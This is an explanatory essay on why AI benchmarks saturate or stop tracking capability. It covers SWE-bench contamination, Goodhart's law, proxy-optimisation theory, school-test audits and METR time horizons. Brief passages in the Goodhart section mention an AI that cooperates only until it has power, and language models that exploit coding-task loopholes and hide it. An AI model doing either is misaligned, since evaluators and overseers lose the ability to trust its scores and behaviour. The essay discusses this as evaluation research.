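# Replacing measures of AI capability when they stop working

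## What it means for a measure to stop tracking capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare new models with older ones and to help decide which models to release. Few benchmarks stay useful for long. Either all the strongest models reach the top score, or scores keep rising for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test's builders meant to measure. Developers then move to another benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether developers can keep replacing benchmarks this way as AI systems get stronger.

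In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also reports a score of 62.7% for Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what it remembers between moves. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the other also kept its hidden reasoning. The two scores leave it unclear how capable Astra is.

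Capability here means what a system can do when it is trying and has adequate tools and instructions. By that definition, 99.9% is the better figure, because 62.7% partly reflects a memory restriction. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it tests every company's models under the same conditions. Neither score measures what Astra can do outside these games, which have deterministic rules and fixed goals. ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

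A benchmark score is a proxy measure, a quantity that people record because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. Optimisation pressure is how hard training, selection or design choices push such a measure upwards. It ranges from none, for a test that no developer looks at, to a lot, for a test that features in every launch announcement.

### Saturation and decoupling

A benchmark saturates when the best models score near the top and evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the start of September, though some of that last jump may come from the harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 scored 97.72%, 99.09% and 100%. The test still separates weaker models, such as Claude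 Sonnet 5.5, which scored 72.44%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. The paper also builds a numerical index of saturation. It uses the term "stagnation" when the top models cluster at a low score, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. It adds that saturation is not always bad, since the task can be considered solved if the benchmark was valid. A saturated benchmark may still be accurate for models that score below its ceiling.

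Decoupling is a different fault, in which a measure moves without a matching change in the capability it stood for. It can happen at any point on the scale, even while scores are still rising. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, each with tests that the repaired code must pass. The best score on it rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem text for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains in the score increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting the results.

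GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them fail without a parameter that the problem statement does not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. Thirty-one tasks out of 500 come to 6.2 percentage points, about the size of the whole six-month rise, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

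A single test can have both faults. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the new model scores 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 78.5%. Because these older vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second set from the previous three months. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%. But the gap between the models was wider on the new set, at 33.5 points compared with 21.5 on the old one, and Astra's score was about seven times Sol's.

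### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law, in its usual modern form, is that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) argued that this lumps together at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave a simple model of each. Distinguishing the mechanisms matters in practice because they have different remedies.

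Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, anyone who picks the highest score is picking partly for luck. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's maximum score at any effort setting, which governs how much reasoning the model does. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 across six settings, and its top score, at "high" effort, was about one point above its score at "max". Some of that gap is probably chance, so a second run would probably score slightly below 99.9%. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact metric. It does little damage, though, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

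Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. The reward model learns from ordinary answers, but hard optimisation produces answers unlike any of those, and its predictions for them may be worthless. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that show the result. The proxy keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure rises for a time and then falls.

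In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example, and said the problem could not arise when choosing between algorithms by test score, because choosing an algorithm does not change how well it performs. SWE-bench Verified is now such an example. Once the answers are in the training data, training raises the score directly. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the projects behind the benchmark are public and many developers train on them.

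Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with its own aims, that takes the measure into account and acts to influence it. Garrabrant's hypothetical example is an AI system that does what people want only while it lacks the power to do otherwise, so its behaviour in training does not predict its later behaviour. Neth cites language models that already exploit loopholes in coding tasks and hide that they do so. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, but expects this to fail against a superintelligent adversary.

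*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because ordinary noise does not make the relationship between a measure and its target collapse. The regressional variant is still the one to start from, because one can work it out exactly.

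### A score as capability plus error

Write a model's score as M = C + E, where C is capability and E is everything else that moves the score, such as luck, faulty questions and familiarity with the test. Suppose that C and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0, so that 0 stands for an average model. The covariance of C and M is then just var(C). Dividing it by the variance of M gives the best estimate of capability from a score:

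expected C given M = M × var(C) / (var(C) + var(E))

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. A model that scores 4 has an expected capability of 2, and the other two points are error. Now suppose developers start to train for this test, some heavily and some hardly at all, so that var(E) rises to 3 while capability stays the same. The fraction falls to a quarter, and a model that scores 4 now has an expected capability of 1.

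High scores also become more common even though no model has become more capable, which is a clear case of decoupling. In the original case, the standard deviation of the scores is about 1.41, and roughly one model in 430 scores 4 or higher. After the test-specific training, the standard deviation is 2, and roughly one in 44 does.

Real test-specific training would raise the average of E as well as its spread. The higher average is the smaller problem, because if every model gains one point, the ranking stays the same and an evaluator who knows the size of the gain can subtract it. Unequal exposure makes the estimate unreliable, because nobody knows how much to subtract from a given model's score.

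Evaluators cannot observe var(E), but they can estimate it with a second test on the same scale whose errors are independent of the first test's. Models that scored 4 on the first test should average 2 on the second if var(E) is 1, or 1 if var(E) is 3. Garrabrant recommends this arrangement, with one proxy to optimise and another to estimate the true value. Machine-learning researchers set aside test data for the same reason.

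In this simple model, selecting harder on the score never lowers expected capability. Each extra point of M raises it, though perhaps by only a hundredth of a point. This steady gain depends on the normal distributions. If errors had much fatter tails than capability, extreme scores would be nearly all error, and the expected capability behind them would sink back towards the average, though not below it. Raising a proxy does actual harm only if it uses something up.

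### When optimising a proxy lowers the true quantity

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. A person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an included one. That would raise the proxy further, so the process would not yet have settled.

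In one example, the designer of a recommender system values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and wellbeing to increase revenue and engagement.

The second theorem gives a condition under which an attribute at its minimum is a disaster. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous, meaning that for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will end at or below that level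 if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose two features, x and y, cannot go below zero and have a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, so optimising it ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2. The condition is too weak because compactness holds in both cases and so cannot distinguish harm from benefit. It is too strong because it fails for any utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

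Neth's substitute, Actual Balance, requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Given the first theorem, optimisation must then eventually produce a state worse than the start. The start at 3 and 3 meets this condition, unlike the start at 2 and 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some feature missing from the proxy above its minimum. It guarantees that optimising the proxy will miss the best outcome (here a total of about 6.64), but not that the result will be worse than the start.

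One can read the features as skills and the budget as training compute, data and staff time. Optimizing for a benchmark then lowers overall capability if it takes resources away from skills the test leaves out, the system already had a fair amount of those skills, and the developer keeps going long enough. If the score rises without weakening the other skills, it merely stops being informative. SWE-bench Verified looks like an example of this milder case. OpenAI found that models had remembered answers, which doesn't indicate that they had become worse programmers.

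The model also assumes a fixed budget, which AI developers don't have. If the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 200, the same one-sided optimisation ends with a total of about 7.6, above the starting total of 6. The shortfall against the best attainable total also grows, from 2.4 to about 5.7. Rapid growth in resources can therefore hide a bad proxy, because the total still improves, though by much less than it could have.

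### The dispute in three claims

These harmful results apply when the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who inspects the world at regular intervals and gives the machine a new proxy, built from the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Each round then increases utility until the candidate attributes for the proxy matter equally. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to the time between inspections, and does not obstruct the change of proxy.

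Neth replies that choosing the right attributes requires knowing the true utility, and people use proxies because they don't know it. Neth proposes a method that requires less knowledge, which is to optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and repeat. Even this requires someone who can tell whether things are getting worse, which is hard when damage shows up late or has several possible causes. When sceptics drop a test of intelligence because machines have passed it, others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often a reasonable way to update an imperfect proxy.

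The view that failing measures are a passing problem amounts to three claims about this cycle:

1. When a measure fails, people notice.
2. Having noticed, they can find a better one.
3. Both of these stay true as AI systems grow stronger.

Optimists accept all three, and the record so far on capability benchmarks gives decent support to the first two. OpenAI found the fault in SWE-bench Verified, though only eighteen months after publishing the benchmark, and recommended a replacement.

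Many alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, contest the claim that people notice when a measure fails. In the comments on *Will capabilities generalise more*, a LessWrong post, John Wentworth objects that whatever people use to notice failures is itself a poor proxy. His objection concerns alignment, and another statement in the same exchange makes this explicit, saying that building systems and fixing their problems gives people robust feedback on capabilities but not on alignment. A sceptic can therefore concede that people notice when a coding test fails and still deny that they would notice when a test of honesty does. One participant answers that human judgement goes wrong mainly in borderline cases, and that people would reliably object to being killed as long as they understood the plan.

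The claim that better measures can be found draws less criticism. Neth doubts it for features that nobody can measure, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread notes that decades of research on human wellbeing have produced only proxies with known problems.

The sides disagree most about the third claim. Sceptics expect stronger systems to defeat the checks, as Garrabrant does with secret metrics. A system that changes faster than people can inspect it would also break the speed condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite side. It starts from a conjecture, made in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. If judging work stays easier than producing it, evaluators may be able to keep up with systems more capable than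 they are.

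## How developers find out that a measure has failed

When a benchmark saturates, the best models' scores bunch together, so an evaluator can spot the problem from the scores alone. Decoupling is harder to detect, because a score that rises through memorisation can look the same as one that rises through improved ability. The evaluator needs a second measure to tell them apart.

### An index of saturation

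The saturation index built by Akhtar and colleagues compares the gap between the highest score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, with the gap that chance alone could produce.

The first step is to estimate the noise in each score. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the usual standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is roughly how far the score would move if the test had used a different sample of questions. The index replaces n with its square root. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the real n the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. The remaining steps are:

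SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

On a test with 400 questions, √n is 20. If the top model scores 94% and the fifth scores 91%, SE is about 0.083 and R is 0.03/0.083, or about 0.36. This gives an S of about 0.88, which is high. If the fifth model scores 70% instead, SE is about 0.115, R is about 2.08 and S is only about 0.01.

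The square root makes the index very cautious. On 400 questions, a lead of 94% to 70% is 96 questions, which is about nine ordinary standard errors but only about two by the index's formula. If the index used n itself, the test with scores of 94% and 91% would get an S of about 0.07 instead of 0.88. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on all their benchmarks, the ranking barely moved (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. So the index is decent at ranking benchmarks by saturation but much less reliable for judging any one of them.

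The formula also does not account for how high the scores are. Five models scoring between 30% and 33% on the same 400 questions would get an S of about 0.96, although they answer most of them incorrectly. An evaluator has to check the scores to rule out this kind of stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks older than five years, but it was already 42.9% among those less than two years old, which means that many tests saturate within two years. The difference between the two age groups is not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers fitted a regression with all the benchmarks' properties at once, age and test size were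 the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation, S, gives a lower value when a test has more questions, even if the scores are the same. When the top score is 94% and the fifth-highest is 91%, S is 0.88 for 400 questions and 0.52 for 10,000. The lower value reflects a real advantage, since more questions help evaluators tell models with close scores apart, but it doesn't show that models take longer to master a larger test.

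Benchmarks with hidden test data had similar saturation to public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the "myths" about what prevents saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter. Models can also reach the top of a hidden test by getting better at the task, so secrecy is unlikely to prevent saturation entirely. It should prevent memorisation, but the index doesn't measure that.

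Expert curation looks more promising. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after long exposure. But ARC-AGI-3 saturated quickly, so this protection has limits.

Age confounds most of the other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, at 33 months old on average compared with 49. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated and also older. So were the 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data. These were about 20 months older than the rest, and people had had longer to find faults in them. With 60 benchmarks and a single snapshot of each leaderboard, the study can show which properties go together but not which ones cause saturation.

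### Audit measures in school testing

An audit measure is one that developers keep out of training and selection so they can use it to check the measure they are optimising. Education researchers developed this method decades ago. Many American states reward or penalise schools based on state test scores. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students and has no direct consequences for them or their teachers. If students are learning more, both scores should rise.

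The developers of Kentucky's state reading test did not find out that it had failed as a measure. Education Week (2008) reports an example from the testing researcher Daniel Koretz, in which the state's fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 while its scores on a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, fell slightly. Koretz concluded that the state gains were "bogus".

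In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) made the same comparison for Texas, where people were calling the results a miracle. Students had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of students. On NAEP the gains were 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. For scale, a trial in Tennessee found a difference of about 0.25 between small and large classes.

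The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white students' scores. On TAAS, the gap shrank a lot. On NAEP, it grew slightly, and by 1998 it was about twice as large as on TAAS. An official who saw only the TAAS scores would have wrongly thought that Texas was reducing the inequality.

Some of the progress was real. In fourth-grade maths, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well ahead of the national trend, although their TAAS gains were larger. Comparing the two sets of gains therefore gives an estimate of how much to discount a score, which is more useful than a pass or fail.

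Klein and colleagues did not establish why the scores diverged. Their most plausible explanation is coaching. Texas published the TAAS questions after each sitting and set very similar ones the next year, and schools spent a lot of class time practising them. They also note that some students may have reached the maximum TAAS score, which would have hidden part of the gain and made the measured discrepancy smaller than the true one.

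A test can be valid when researchers first check it and stop being valid once rewards depend on it. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) credits earlier work by Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence gathered when stakes are low cannot justify using a test when they are high. The same should apply to an AI benchmark that researchers validate before developers start competing on it.

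Audit measures have their own weaknesses. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, a much smaller difference than in Texas in the 1990s. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because states teach to their own curricula and NAEP does not follow any one of them. NAEP trends are also noisy, because it usually tests only about 1,750 students per state, subject and grade. Since 2015, only 38% of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends has reflected real differences, and the rest has been sampling error.

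reardon and colleagues therefore use the two tests together. Historically, if one state gained a point more than another on its own test, it gained only about a fifth of a point more on NAEP. They subtract the average excess from each state's gain and count only a fifth of what sets that state apart from the others. This is the same kind of fraction as the one in the formula for a score made of capability plus error, but here the researchers estimated it from data. The resulting prediction of a state's true NAEP trend has a typical error of 0.025 standard deviations, while the observed NAEP trend has a typical error of 0.046.

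That result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because true trends differ so little between states that guessing the average for all of them would give an error of about 0.032. An inflated score is still useful if someone has measured how inflated it usually is and the inflation stays steady. In these data the inflation was not very steady, averaging about zero in 2011–13 and 0.085 in 2013–15, though few states had comparable tests in the second period.

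### Fresh copies of old AI tests

AI researchers can check an old test by writing new questions by the same method and seeing whether models score as well on them as on the originals. This costs less than a national assessment.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had been the main benchmark in computer vision for most of the decade. They followed the original procedure to make the new set, ImageNetV2, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This pattern suggests that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their models to quirks of the old photographs, since the newest models should then have lost the most.

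Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the two sets. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 percentage points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

In 2024 the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems written by people to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored only slightly lower or no lower. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. Even these models could solve many of the new problems,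 so memorisation did not fully explain their scores.

The two cases suggest comparing how far each model's score falls on a fresh copy of a test, because it is hard to tell from the average drop alone why scores fell. If every model's score falls by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder. If some models' scores fall much more than those of other models of similar strength, those models were probably trained on the old questions.

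### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Memorised answers were only one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. The other was that many of its tests rejected correct code.

OpenAI examined the tests for 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. For instance, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which isn't named in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs. The remaining seven had other faults.

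The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If all of them were unsolvable and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best model already scored 80.9%, so models could raise the score very little further without having seen the answers. GPT-5.2's success on faulty problems that were nearly impossible to solve first alerted OpenAI to the contamination.

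OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorisation. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its human-written fix, and had it question each model over 15 turns. A separate model judged how much of the answer each one revealed. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. In one, Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from the code word for word.

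None of this shows how many points memorisation added to scores, so OpenAI went further than its evidence when it wrote that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world ability. Testing models on a newly written copy of the benchmark, in the style of GSM1k, would have measured the inflation. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar overall judgement and now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

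Both of these problems concern whether a model can pass the tests, which is a separate question from whether code that passes is any good. The evaluation organisation METR examined the second question in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the software projects behind the benchmark to review 296 patches written by AI models. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

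The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Strictness or inconsistency therefore accounts for a good part of any rejection rate. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, scores from the automatic tests were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores (about 35 points without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

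Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The style problems are less worrying because a better prompt might fix them. METR points out that the models had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's full capability, and the study compares a score with useful work when elicitation is weak. The correction may also be off. If maintainers approved some of the old human patches because they recognised them, the true baseline is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

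The study is weaker evidence of decoupling than its headline number suggests. If the gap were constant, the benchmark would overstate every model by the same amount, and improvements on it would still be real. Decoupling requires the gap to grow. It grew by about 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, it grew by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of growth. The gap shrank in one of the three projects.

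METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. It defended this with a check in which maintainers accepted failing patches for only one of 27 problems, which is a small sample. OpenAI found 82 problems whose tests or descriptions could make good code fail. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, and a patch can fail a faulty test and also be bad. Together, the studies indicate that the tests pass some bad patches and fail some good ones, so the score could be too high for one model and too low for another.

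OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the problems. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem. The researcher judged 200 problems broken and the engineers judged 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 problems were broken.

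If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken problems amounting to at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Problems with tests so lax that they accept an incomplete repair make up only 4% to 9% of the benchmark, depending on who counted. The model must therefore also have passed problems with misleading descriptions or overly strict tests, which would take a lucky guess or prior knowledge of the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models got such knowledge by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which is why Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark.

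A separate audit, described on the LessWrong page *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable. Several groups using different methods noticed that something was wrong, which is good evidence for the optimists' claim that people notice when capability benchmarks fail. OpenAI says such faults are now easier to find because models can read through every problem, test and failed attempt. However, the groups noticed only after scores were already high and developers had relied on them for months.

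### What audits miss

An audit works only if the second measure has different errors from the first. In the earlier example, capability had a variance of 1 and error a variance of 3, so models that scored 4 averaged 1 on an independent second test. If two of the three units of error variance came from something that affects both tests equally, such as a shared format that developers train for, the same models would average 3 on the audit. The evaluator would conclude that three of the four points reflect capability, when only one does.

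In Texas, for example, Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 students in 20 schools other tests a few weeks after the state's TAAS tests. Schools' average scores on TAAS maths and TAAS reading had a correlation of 0.85, so anyone using one to check the other would have been reassured. But the correlation between TAAS maths and an independent maths test was 0.02. Something about the TAAS programme apparently raised both of its scores in the same schools. *RAND versus RAND*, a critical examination of the study in Education Next, notes that the researchers had collected this sample for other purposes, and Klein and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

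SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro share errors because both took problems from the histories of software projects and relied on tests that programmers had written to check one particular change. Those tests often reject other correct solutions, and the answers for public projects are on the internet. Agreement between the two benchmarks would therefore have been weak evidence that either was accurate. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, which would remove this shared source of error but cost much more per problem.

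The other weakness is that a good audit measure attracts attention. Ho and Polikoff call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because states and large districts see their results published and compared. In AI, a measure can gain this attention within months. SWE-Bench Pro could have served as a check on the main coding benchmark, but it became the main benchmark itself when OpenAI recommended it to other developers.

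An audit measure can become unreliable even if no one trains on it. Suppose a developer makes ten equally capable versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the audit. That score will on average overstate the model's true level by about 1.5 standard deviations of noise, an effect called regressional Goodhart. If the developer keeps choosing models this way, they will gradually fit the peculiarities of that test. The same applies to any measure that developers keep out of alignment training but consult when deciding which model to release. Evaluators can slow the process by running the audit rarely, withholding the results from the people who choose between versions, and writing new questions each time.

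## Building harder tests, and what each replacement costs

The scores developers choose to publish show how they move from saturated benchmarks to harder ones. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) collected scores that developers had published by August 2026 for Indian models and for four of the strongest models elsewhere, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The Indian model Sarvam-105B did best on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. None of the four leading models had a published score on either.

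Their developers report scores on newer tests instead. The scores below are percentages from Agarwal and Jain's survey, and models released since August probably score higher.

| Test | Released | Best of the four leading models | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | not reported | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 2023 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 78.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 2024 | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) | 81.7 |
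| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (specialist questions) | 2025 | 64.7 (Claude Opus 5) | 11.2 |

Sarvam-105B trails the best of the leading models by about 10 points on MMLU-Pro and by over 53 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its 90.6% on MMLU alone would not have shown how far behind it was.

Saturation doesn't fully explain which tests developers drop. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 94.1% leaves only about 12 wrong answers, but developers still report the test. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the four on SWE-Bench Pro, but Anthropic published no results for it on three other coding tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol had the top reported scores. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic skipped those tests or ran them and kept the results private.

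### Measuring difficulty in human time

Each switch also breaks the record. Nobody can say how much better 65% on Humanity's Last Exam is than 90% on MMLU. METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem by expressing capability in a unit that stays the same when the tasks change. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

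1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
2. It runs each model six times on every task and checks the successes for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
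4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. One can solve this for the horizon at any success rate p, which METR gives as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.6 instead, success falls more gradually with length and the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in how far one can rely on them.

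The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. The human times also come from newcomers to the task, so someone who already knows the project might finish a two-hour task much sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

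METR can add longer tasks without starting a new scale, which is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizon's long-run doubling time was 195.8 days on the old suite and 196.5 days on the new one. This is good evidence that the unit still works when the tasks change, although the two suites shared many tasks.

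### How the tasks ran out

The larger suite lasted about a month. In its February progress report, METR called the suite nearly saturated and said it needed even longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, succeeded at over 80% of the tasks and reliably failed only about a dozen.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for this model as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about two years of progress at the long-run doubling time. The interval is so wide because locating the point where a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. Few of the suite's tasks are long enough for that, and their lengths are often guesses. Only five of the 31 longest have measured human times.

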